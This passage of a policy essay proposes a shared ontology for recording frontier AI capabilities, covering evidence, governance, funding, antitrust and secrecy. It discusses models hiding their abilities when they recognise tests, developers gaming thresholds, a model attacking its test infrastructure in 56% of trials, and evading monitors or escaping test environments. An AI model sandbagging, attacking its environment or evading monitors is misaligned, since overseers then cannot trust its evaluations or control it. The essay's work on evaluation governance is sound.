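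- *The cause.* If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That falls short if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but not if it only has to be a plausible main cause.

Precise records would also have prevented a small confusion. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents this informal range as a confidence interval.

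Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and offers a rough check. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast to reach the threshold. Research on algorithms needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises the required speed-up to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

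This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and people are poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. None of the eight evidence codes fits this case, since METR isn't the developer and readers can't see the test. This case needs a ninth code, for an independent evaluator's statement about confidential evidence. Such a statement should count for more than a developer's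 statement but less than a published result.

Anthropic's expectation would get the code for forecasts (FC). A forecast can still be a good reason to act, because if better security takes six months to build, a company that waits until it observes the doubling will be six months late. The record should give the expected date and a probability, so that others can check later how good the company's forecasts are. Over a few years this would produce a set of past judgements with known outcomes, which capability tests lack.

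Interpreting a number so close to the threshold still required judgement. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A record with the estimate and its interval would have made the August wording matter much less.

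### Failed tests and hidden abilities

Passing a hard test adds more points than failing it removes. Suppose 60% of capable models pass and 5% of incapable ones pass by luck or cheating. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is capable by 12, which adds about 3.4 points. A failure multiplies them by 0.42 (40% ÷ 95%), which removes about 1.2 points and lowers a prior of 10% only to 4.5%.

Repeating the test normally helps, but it stops helping if a model can recognise tests and hide what it can do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable model would hide its ability every time. If the probability that the model is capable starts at 10%, it can't fall below about 2.2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92), even after a thousand failures. That is below the 5% cut-off for full safeguards in the table above, but still above the 1% cut-off for extra monitoring, so the monitoring would still be needed. To lower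 the probability further, testers would need a different kind of evidence, such as results from retraining the model to perform at its best or examining its internal workings.

### Aiming just below the line

Developers can change their models in response to published criteria, whereas a gene variant doesn't change when a laboratory publishes its criteria. The more exactly an ontology defines an activity, the easier it is to build or test a model so that it stays just below the threshold. A developer could train a model to fail one known test, stop improving the test prompts once the score approached the threshold, or divide an ability between two models that customers can combine.

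The developer could also test again. Suppose a policy requires action at 80% and Heron's true success rate is 82%. On a random set of 50 bugs, Heron has a 28% chance of scoring below 80%. If the developer tries five different sets, it has about an 81% chance of getting at least one score below 80%. This can happen even if the developer is honest, because people easily think of reasons why the high scores were flukes.

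The best protection against developers gaming a threshold is to record every run, including those they consider faulty, and to let outsiders choose some of the tests. Curators can publish what counts as success while keeping the test items private. Policies can also start some measures well below the main threshold, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds, so that a developer gains little by scoring just under the main one.

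### Capability is only part of the risk

A model that has crossed a threshold isn't necessarily more dangerous in use than one that hasn't. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding test infrastructure instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

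Astra is still the more capable model despite these two results. If each attempt to get around the refusals independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in eight tries, although OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the refusals. Astra may also have recognised that the opportunity to cheat was a trap. But someone who looked only at the capability records would expect Astra to be the more likely of the two to attack its own test environment, and in these tests it was the less likely.

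## Who should run the ontology, pay for it and see its sensitive parts?

Several organisations should probably share responsibility for the ontology. An independent scientific consortium could write the terms and annotations, government institutes could hold the evidence that is too dangerous to publish, and developers could pay much of the cost without controlling the definitions. This is more complicated than using a single host, but each of the obvious hosts lacks something important.

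### Four possible hosts

| Host | Independence | Speed | Access to evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consortium, like the Gene Ontology's | High, if no funder dominates | Days to weeks for a new term | Only what others publish or submit | None, unless people choose to use its terms |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Low | Fast when members agree | The best, including unreleased models | Over its own members |
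| Government institutes | Independent of developers but not of ministers | Months | Good, but mostly voluntary | Influential advice, few legal powers |
| Formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Fairly high, with rules for balanced membership | Usually years | None of its own | High once a law cites the standard |

An industry body could start soonest. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and worrying capabilities, and the Forum has already proposed a common scale for jailbreaks. A more ambitious body may follow. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies are discussing a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which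 oversees US brokers. Hassabis wants the body to test the most powerful systems before release and expects most of its money to come from industry.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies writing them. FINRA's example only partly answers his objection, because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most changes to its rules. OpenAI has promised to start a voluntary standards effort with other developers "with or without government support". Without that support, nobody outside the industry would supervise the effort or approve changes to its standards.

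Government institutes have better evidence than a consortium would. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI depends on developers' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make them share models. An institute that published an unwelcome annotation could find it harder to get the next model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, lists the missing powers among the gaps in British regulation. The first gap on its list is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks, which is partly a problem of vocabulary.

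Governments also change their minds about what such institutes are for. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. Its US counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A new name needn't change an institute's technical work, but an ontology's terms should stay stable when a government's priorities change. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless proposes making the US centre the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

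The institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would be less exposed to any one government. It has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network was formed in 2024 and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The document covers automated evaluation of language models, which is only one of the kinds of evidence an ontology would need to record. At this pace, the network could approve a core set of terms but couldn't handle weekly requests for new ones.

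A formal standards body is slower still. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years, and ISO sells copies of most of its standards, which conflicts with the open licence that the OBO Foundry requires. But governments and buyers already know how to cite ISO documents. It would make sense to send ISO the terms that have stayed the same for several years and leave the rest with the consortium.

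The consortium is the best choice for the daily work, mainly because its reputation would depend on the terms being useful to everyone. It would have to get access to results through written agreements in which institutes and developers promise to submit them in the common format.

### Two precedents for official use

A consortium doesn't need legal authority of its own if a regulator relies on its work. In December 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognised ClinGen's expert-curated data on genetic variants. This was the first time it had accepted a public database of this kind.

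A company that wants approval for a genetic test has to show, among other things, that the variants it reports are linked to the disease. Since the decision, companies have been able to cite ClinGen's classifications as valid scientific evidence for that link, instead of collecting all of it themselves. They still have to show that the test detects the variant accurately. The recognition covers only ClinGen's classifications of inherited variants for diseases that a carrier is very likely to develop.

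The FDA examined ClinGen's procedures rather than redoing every classification. Its guidance from earlier in 2018 asks whether a database:

- publishes its operating procedures and the evidence behind each classification;
- keeps track of versions;
- trains its curators and manages their conflicts of interest;
- protects private information;
- has a plan for preserving the data if it closes.

A regulator could ask the same questions of a capability ontology. If the regulator were satisfied, a developer could cite an annotation in its safety documents under rules such as California's SB 53 or the EU's code of practice. The regulator would still decide whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Because developers keep updating their models, the regulator would have to apply its recognition to records of an exact model version.

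The second precedent is the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Researchers can order DNA by post, and suppliers check the orders to stop anyone from assembling a dangerous pathogen. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers first had to look for sequences from listed pathogens and toxins, and from October 2026 they were due to look for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

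Applying the wider rule requires information about what genes do. Many of a dangerous bacterium's genes do ordinary jobs, such as copying DNA, and have close relatives in harmless bacteria. The Gene Ontology (GO) has terms for how a pathogen acts on its host, which screening software can use to tell a toxin gene from a harmless one. Aleksander and colleagues list host-pathogen interactions among the areas GO has substantially revised in the past three years.

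This kind of use is less formal than the FDA's recognition and also riskier. GO's terms were useful for screening because biologists had already written them for research, and no regulator had to approve them first. But a supplier that treated a gene with no annotation as safe would let through any toxin that curators hadn't reached. (An executive order in May 2025 called for a revision or replacement of the screening framework, so its requirements may have changed.)

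### What it costs, and how the money runs out

Curation is cheap compared with the research it records. Peter Karp, who directs EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*, estimated in 2016 that over five years the project had spent an average of $219 to curate each article. This was less than 0.1% of what the research behind the article cost. At that rate, curating the roughly 5,000 papers that GO's curators process each year would cost about $1.1 million.

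Funders still find curation easy to cut, perhaps because a database looks finished to people who only use it. The US National Science Foundation ended support for TAIR, the main database for the plant *Arabidopsis*, in 2013, and TAIR survived by charging for subscriptions. FlyBase, the fruit fly database, lost its main US grant in 2025 when the government cut Harvard's research funding, and it asked users for donations. GO can lose curators through cuts like these even when its own grant is safe.

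The most relevant scare involved the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue in computer security. It gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, which security teams worldwide use to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US government. On 15 April 2025, news spread that the contract would expire the next day. The government extended it at the last minute, for about 11 months.

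The catalogue never stopped, but the scare led members of its board to announce a foundation that would make it independent of any single government, and led others to promote alternative systems of identifiers. If several catalogues numbered the same flaw separately, somebody would have to match the numbers, and the advantage of a shared identifier would be lost. A capability ontology could also split into competing versions if its funder missed a single payment.

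The budget below uses two of the workloads estimated earlier: 30 terms annotated by hand, and 200 terms with an AI agent writing the drafts. It assumes $150,000 a year for a curator or editor and $200,000 for an engineer or manager, including overheads. The other figures are guesses.

| Annual cost | 30 terms | 200 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Curators (1.5 or 3) | $225,000 | $450,000 |
| Ontology editors (0.5 or 1) | $75,000 | $150,000 |
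| Software engineers (1 or 2) | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Management and legal work (1 or 2) | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Expert panels | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Secure storage and review of restricted evidence | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Running the AI agent | None | $40,000 |
| Outside audit | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,020,000** | **$2,080,000** |
| Annotations | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| Cost per annotation | $850 | $260 |

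The smaller version is expensive per annotation because it needs security, management and software no matter how few records it holds. Curators account for less than a quarter of either total, so replacing all of them with AI agents wouldn't save much. The budget doesn't cover tests, so the project would cost far more if developers and institutes weren't running them anyway.

Companies that build frontier models can easily afford even $2 million a year, so the difficulty is getting the money without giving funders control. One solution is to cap each funder's share at a fifth of the budget and use five-year contracts that end in different years. Developers could pay a fee for each model that curators annotate, regardless of the result. Governments and foundations could pay the rest.

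In the smaller version, losing a funder that provided a fifth of the budget would still remove $204,000, nearly the whole cost of the curators. The consortium should therefore save enough to run for a year without income. Building that reserve over five years would add about a fifth to each annual budget. The consortium should also deposit every release in a public archive, so that a new host could take over if the money ran out anyway.

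### When developers supply the evidence and the experts

Developers would provide much of the evidence, and they also employ many of the people best able to interpret it. A consortium that excluded them would make avoidable mistakes, but one that let them vote on everything would have little credibility. A few rules would deal with most of the problem:

- A developer's employees may submit evidence and argue about definitions, but they may not vote on the record of any frontier model.
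- Experts declare jobs, consulting fees and shares. A former employee who kept stock may have more to lose than a current one without any.
- A developer that submits one run from a series of tests submits them all. If it refuses, the curator marks the record as selected by the developer.
- A new definition doesn't apply to tests that have already begun, so nobody can move a boundary after seeing the score.
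- Panels publish their votes and any dissenting reasons. They can withhold a name if publishing it would put someone at risk.

The first rule is strict because a developer's employees can have a conflict of interest even when the panel is judging a competitor's model. Suppose three of a panel's nine members work for different developers, and the panel has to decide whether a model from one of those companies broke into a hardened target. Excluding only that company's employee would leave two who work for competitors, which may benefit if the model's release is delayed. Those two may also hesitate to set a strict precedent that will apply to their own employers next year. It is simpler for all three to give advice and for the other six to vote.

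People who don't work for a developer can still have conflicts of interest. An academic might want a grant from one, and a government tester might worry about losing access to its models. In some small fields, every expert has ties to developers. The panel should then use a conflicted expert and publish the conflict, because an uninformed vote would be worse.

### The antitrust problem

Rival developers can share a definition of "hardened" without restricting what any of them sells. If they also agreed not to release models that break into hardened targets, they would be limiting what they sell, and agreements among competitors to do that are generally suspect under US law. The ontology is therefore legally safer if it only defines and records capabilities, while each developer sets its own threshold or a government sets one for everyone.

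Companies can break competition law by capturing the process that sets a technical standard. In the 1980s, a US association considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, in its model electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel conduit makers had no immunity from antitrust law, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code.

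Large AI developers could do something similar without packing a meeting, by supporting a definition under which a cheap open model counts as dangerous, knowing that its small developer can't afford the safeguards. This is close to Gomez's complaint. The best protection is to let any developer take part and to require a published, technical reason for each definition. Panels whose voting members have no stake in the outcome would also help.

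Developers should send test results for unreleased models only to the curators. Otherwise, OpenAI's engineers could learn from the database that Anthropic's next model had failed a test, and use this to plan their own release. The curators would publish the record when the model comes out or after a fixed period, but could tell the authorities sooner if a serious danger justified it.

None of this guarantees that a court would approve. A US law from 2004 protects registered standards bodies from triple damages, but not the companies that participate in them. If developers want to agree on when to slow down, they need a government to set the rule or clearly authorise the agreement, which an ontology can't do.

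### Who may see the evidence

Most of the ontology should be public, because people can't use or criticise definitions they can't read. But some of the evidence should stay private. A transcript of a model breaking into a network could show an attacker how to do the same, and published test questions could end up in the next model's training data.

Geneticists have run a system of this kind for years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps genetic and medical data in the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). Anyone can read descriptions of the studies. To see data on individuals, researchers submit an application describing their planned project, which an official at their institution co-signs. An NIH committee then checks whether the project fits what the participants consented to. Approved researchers promise not to identify participants or pass the data on, and must renew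 their access.

A capability ontology could use three tiers:

| Tier | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public terms | Identifiers, definitions, relations, mappings to policies, and the reasons for changes | Everyone |
| Summary annotations | The model, the state of its safeguards, the success rate, the number of attempts, the evaluator, and which details are missing or withheld | Everyone, after a delay if the model is unreleased or a flaw is still unfixed |
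| Restricted evidence | Transcripts, working exploits, test items and detailed elicitation methods | Approved reviewers, on the host's own computers |

The public would see that Heron, the imaginary coding model, wrote valid tests for 41 of 50 bugs. An approved reviewer could also read the 50 bug reports and Heron's answers. Gray Swan's tracker already works roughly like this, publishing each model's results and keeping the test items private.

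In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that a genetic study can expose its participants even if it publishes only how common each variant was among them. Someone who has a person's DNA can check whether those frequencies lean slightly towards that person's variants. The lean at any one variant is tiny, but over many thousands of variants it can show that the person took part. NIH responded by moving such summaries behind its access controls, and in 2018 it made most of them public again after reconsidering the risks and benefits.

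Annotations on AI could combine in a similar way. One record might show that a model succeeded only with a certain type of tool, and another that it succeeded only against a certain type of system. An attacker who read both would know what to try first. A reviewer should therefore read each record alongside related ones before it is published. The public terms for the most dangerous subjects, especially biology, may also have to stay fairly broad.

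The analogy with genetics fails in two ways. NIH can withdraw access from a researcher who leaks data, but nobody can take back a working exploit once attackers have it. Reviewers should therefore work on the host's computers instead of downloading files. Developers also have a commercial interest in secrecy, whereas patients mainly want to protect their privacy. A company could describe an embarrassing result as hazardous, so somebody outside the company should decide what stays restricted.

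Governments have often chosen more secrecy than this. In early 2024, techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that AISI would not disclose its detailed results and methods because disclosure could let people manipulate the tests. AISI now publishes much more. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to the test, but it also prevents outside researchers from pointing out bad definitions, and a developer may not know which models the government considers dangerous.

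The worry about manipulation justifies hiding test items, but it is a poor reason to hide definitions. Students who know that an exam covers algebra still have to learn algebra, unless they have also seen the questions. Each restricted item should also have a stated reason for the restriction and a review date. An exploit may be safe to publish after a year if everyone has patched the flaw it uses, but a method for making a pathogen may never be.

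Random audits can replace some of the missing outside scrutiny. Suppose independent reviewers compare 60 randomly chosen annotations a year with the restricted evidence. If 5% of all annotations are wrong, the reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% are wrong, the chance drops to 45%. Random audits would catch a careless curator but could easily miss one falsified record about an important model, so reviewers should also check every record that a threshold decision relies on.

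### The proposals of autumn 2026

Several organisations called for common standards in the autumn of 2026. Some of their proposals would need shared capability terms much more than others.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy paper from November that names no author, objects to companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and proposes a common hazard scale instead. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set its levels and the safeguards for each, test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to their models.

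The paper takes the hazard categories for US nuclear facilities as one of its models. Those categories depend partly on how much of each radioactive material a building holds, which inspectors can measure. There is no such quantity for the ability to break into a network, so the agencies would have to define the activity first and then decide how reliably a model must perform it. Six months is very little time to do both from scratch. An existing set of terms would let the agencies concentrate on choosing the levels. Otherwise, they would probably borrow developers' wording and write its inconsistencies into federal rules.

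OpenAI's proposal of 21 September would need shared terms for a narrower subject. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and common ways to report incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three areas for standards:

- progress towards AI that improves itself, and how much research inside a company is already autonomous;
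- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate review;
- the classification, tracking and reporting of incidents, with common levels of severity.

The first area would need separate terms for AI research, which developers' thresholds now lack. Incident reports would also be more useful if they cited the capability involved, because evaluators could then check whether any test had predicted it. OpenAI wants the US centre and national industry bodies to set the standards, and stresses that the standards would not be licences or a compulsory review before release. Each country would decide whether to put the standards into law.

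OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further by proposing limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems a little harsh, since a rule requiring proof of safeguards would constrain companies if somebody enforced it, but so far nobody is responsible for doing so.

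OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, needs no capability terms. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using it to compare developers, and includes OpenAI's own figures although they help competitors. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that a model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers would still have to agree on how to measure it, because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, assigning it the same probability, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has one of about 13.5 (8^(250/200)). A fair comparison would need the same test passages and a measure that doesn't depend on tokens, such as the average uncertainty per character.

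OpenAI also thinks that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity doesn't measure that, so testers would need terms for particular abilities, such as completing a forbidden task without a monitor detecting it, and would need to record which monitor they used.

The British plan is more modest. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), the AI Security Institute offers to work with developers on practices for managing risks that now arise during development, before a model is released. The institute hopes the results could later inform formal standards, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements. Many such practices, like logging what AI agents do, don't need capability terms, but a rule that applies only to models able to escape from a test environment would need a definition of escape.

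The White House's voluntary agreement with developers would probably need shared terms least. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the companies' Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities as a path towards self-regulation. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due under the White House agreement by 31 January 2027. An auditor can check whether a company has a safety team or followed its own procedures, without knowing exactly what its models can do. Shared terms would become necessary if the standards required stronger controls for more capable models, because two auditors could otherwise put the same model in different capability groups.

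No ontology will be ready by January, but the consortium could write a first draft of the 30 most important terms within a few months. It could start with the terms for cyberattacks and automated research, where developers and testers have published the most evidence. The White House, OpenAI and AISI could each cite the draft with its release date, and later replace their own definitions with the draft's if they proved useful.
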